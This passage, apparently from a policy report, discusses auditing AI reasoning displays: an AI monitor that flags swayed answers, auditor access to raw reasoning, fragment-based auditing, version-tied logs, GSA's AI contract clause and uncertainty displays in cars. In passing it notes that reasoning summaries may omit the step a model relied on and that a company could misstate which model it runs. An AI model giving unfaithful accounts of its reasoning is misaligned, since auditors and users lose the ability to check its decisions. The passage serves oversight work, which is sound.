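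The statement does approve using an AI monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, because the monitor was right in all 22 cases tested. By the calculation used for the 60 drives, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%. A simple rule based only on the final answer also got all 22 right, so the reasoning text wasn't needed. A statement like this is useful to an auditor but too long to show in a thinking panel.

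#### Raw reasoning for auditors

Access to raw reasoning would let auditors measure how faithful and complete thinking summaries are. In 2025, Asimov's Addendum proposed giving full reasoning to businesses that use AI in critical applications, enough data to safety researchers for them to test their methods, and auditable decision processes to regulators.

Companies would object that rivals could copy the reasoning. This is a strong reason not to publish all of it, but the objection is weak if an auditor reads 1,000 conversations on the company's own computers, because the copying campaigns Anthropic described were thousands of times larger.

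Privacy is a more serious problem, because reasoning often repeats what users typed, including names and medical details. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training doesn't. Auditors could write their own prompts or recruit volunteers, but those conversations might not resemble ordinary use.

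*TRUST* (2025) proposes mixing reasoning from several companies to hide its source, cutting it into small pieces for human or AI auditors, and storing their verdicts in a record that nobody can alter. But a small piece can still contain someone's name. Auditors who see only pieces also can't tell whether a summary left out the most important part. They can judge whether a step is logical, but not whether the model relied on it.

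#### Logs tied to the software version

A test of one version may not apply to the next, so a useful log would record which versions of the system and the display were running, along with what the user saw and what the system did. Such logs cost money to store, can reveal where people have been, and may become evidence against the company in court. Outsiders also have to trust the company to keep them honestly, and Ansari points out that a company could lie about which model it is running.

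The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the US government, has proposed related requirements. An early 2026 draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new model for 30 days before removing the old one. Suppliers also had to let the government run its own automated tests at any time.

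The draft also required systems that reason, search or act as agents to summarise their intermediate steps in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, in the user interface. This came close to requiring a thinking panel, but the draft did not require a test of whether the summaries were accurate.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a suppliers' trade group, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can't compel disclosure of intermediate steps, presumably because the model often belongs to another company. A June revision had already exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

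The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA had revised the wording twice, so the first draft is evidence of what a buyer wanted, not of what suppliers now have to do. The final version combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) that private companies copy that structure. A buyer with such a right could repeat steps 3 to 5 before each model change.

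#### Visible uncertainty

Showing uncertainty helps users directly, as well as auditors. GSA's first draft required systems to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information was incomplete or contradictory, but the rule covered answers, not displays. Showing a probability reveals much less to a rival than showing the reasoning, and it needn't expose anyone's personal data.

The drawbacks of showing uncertainty are mostly in design and sales, since more figures clutter the screen and can make passengers anxious. The company also has to check that the figures are calibrated, initially and after each update. A robotaxi company could reasonably make the uncertainty display optional, but a car that needs its driver to supervise it should always show it.
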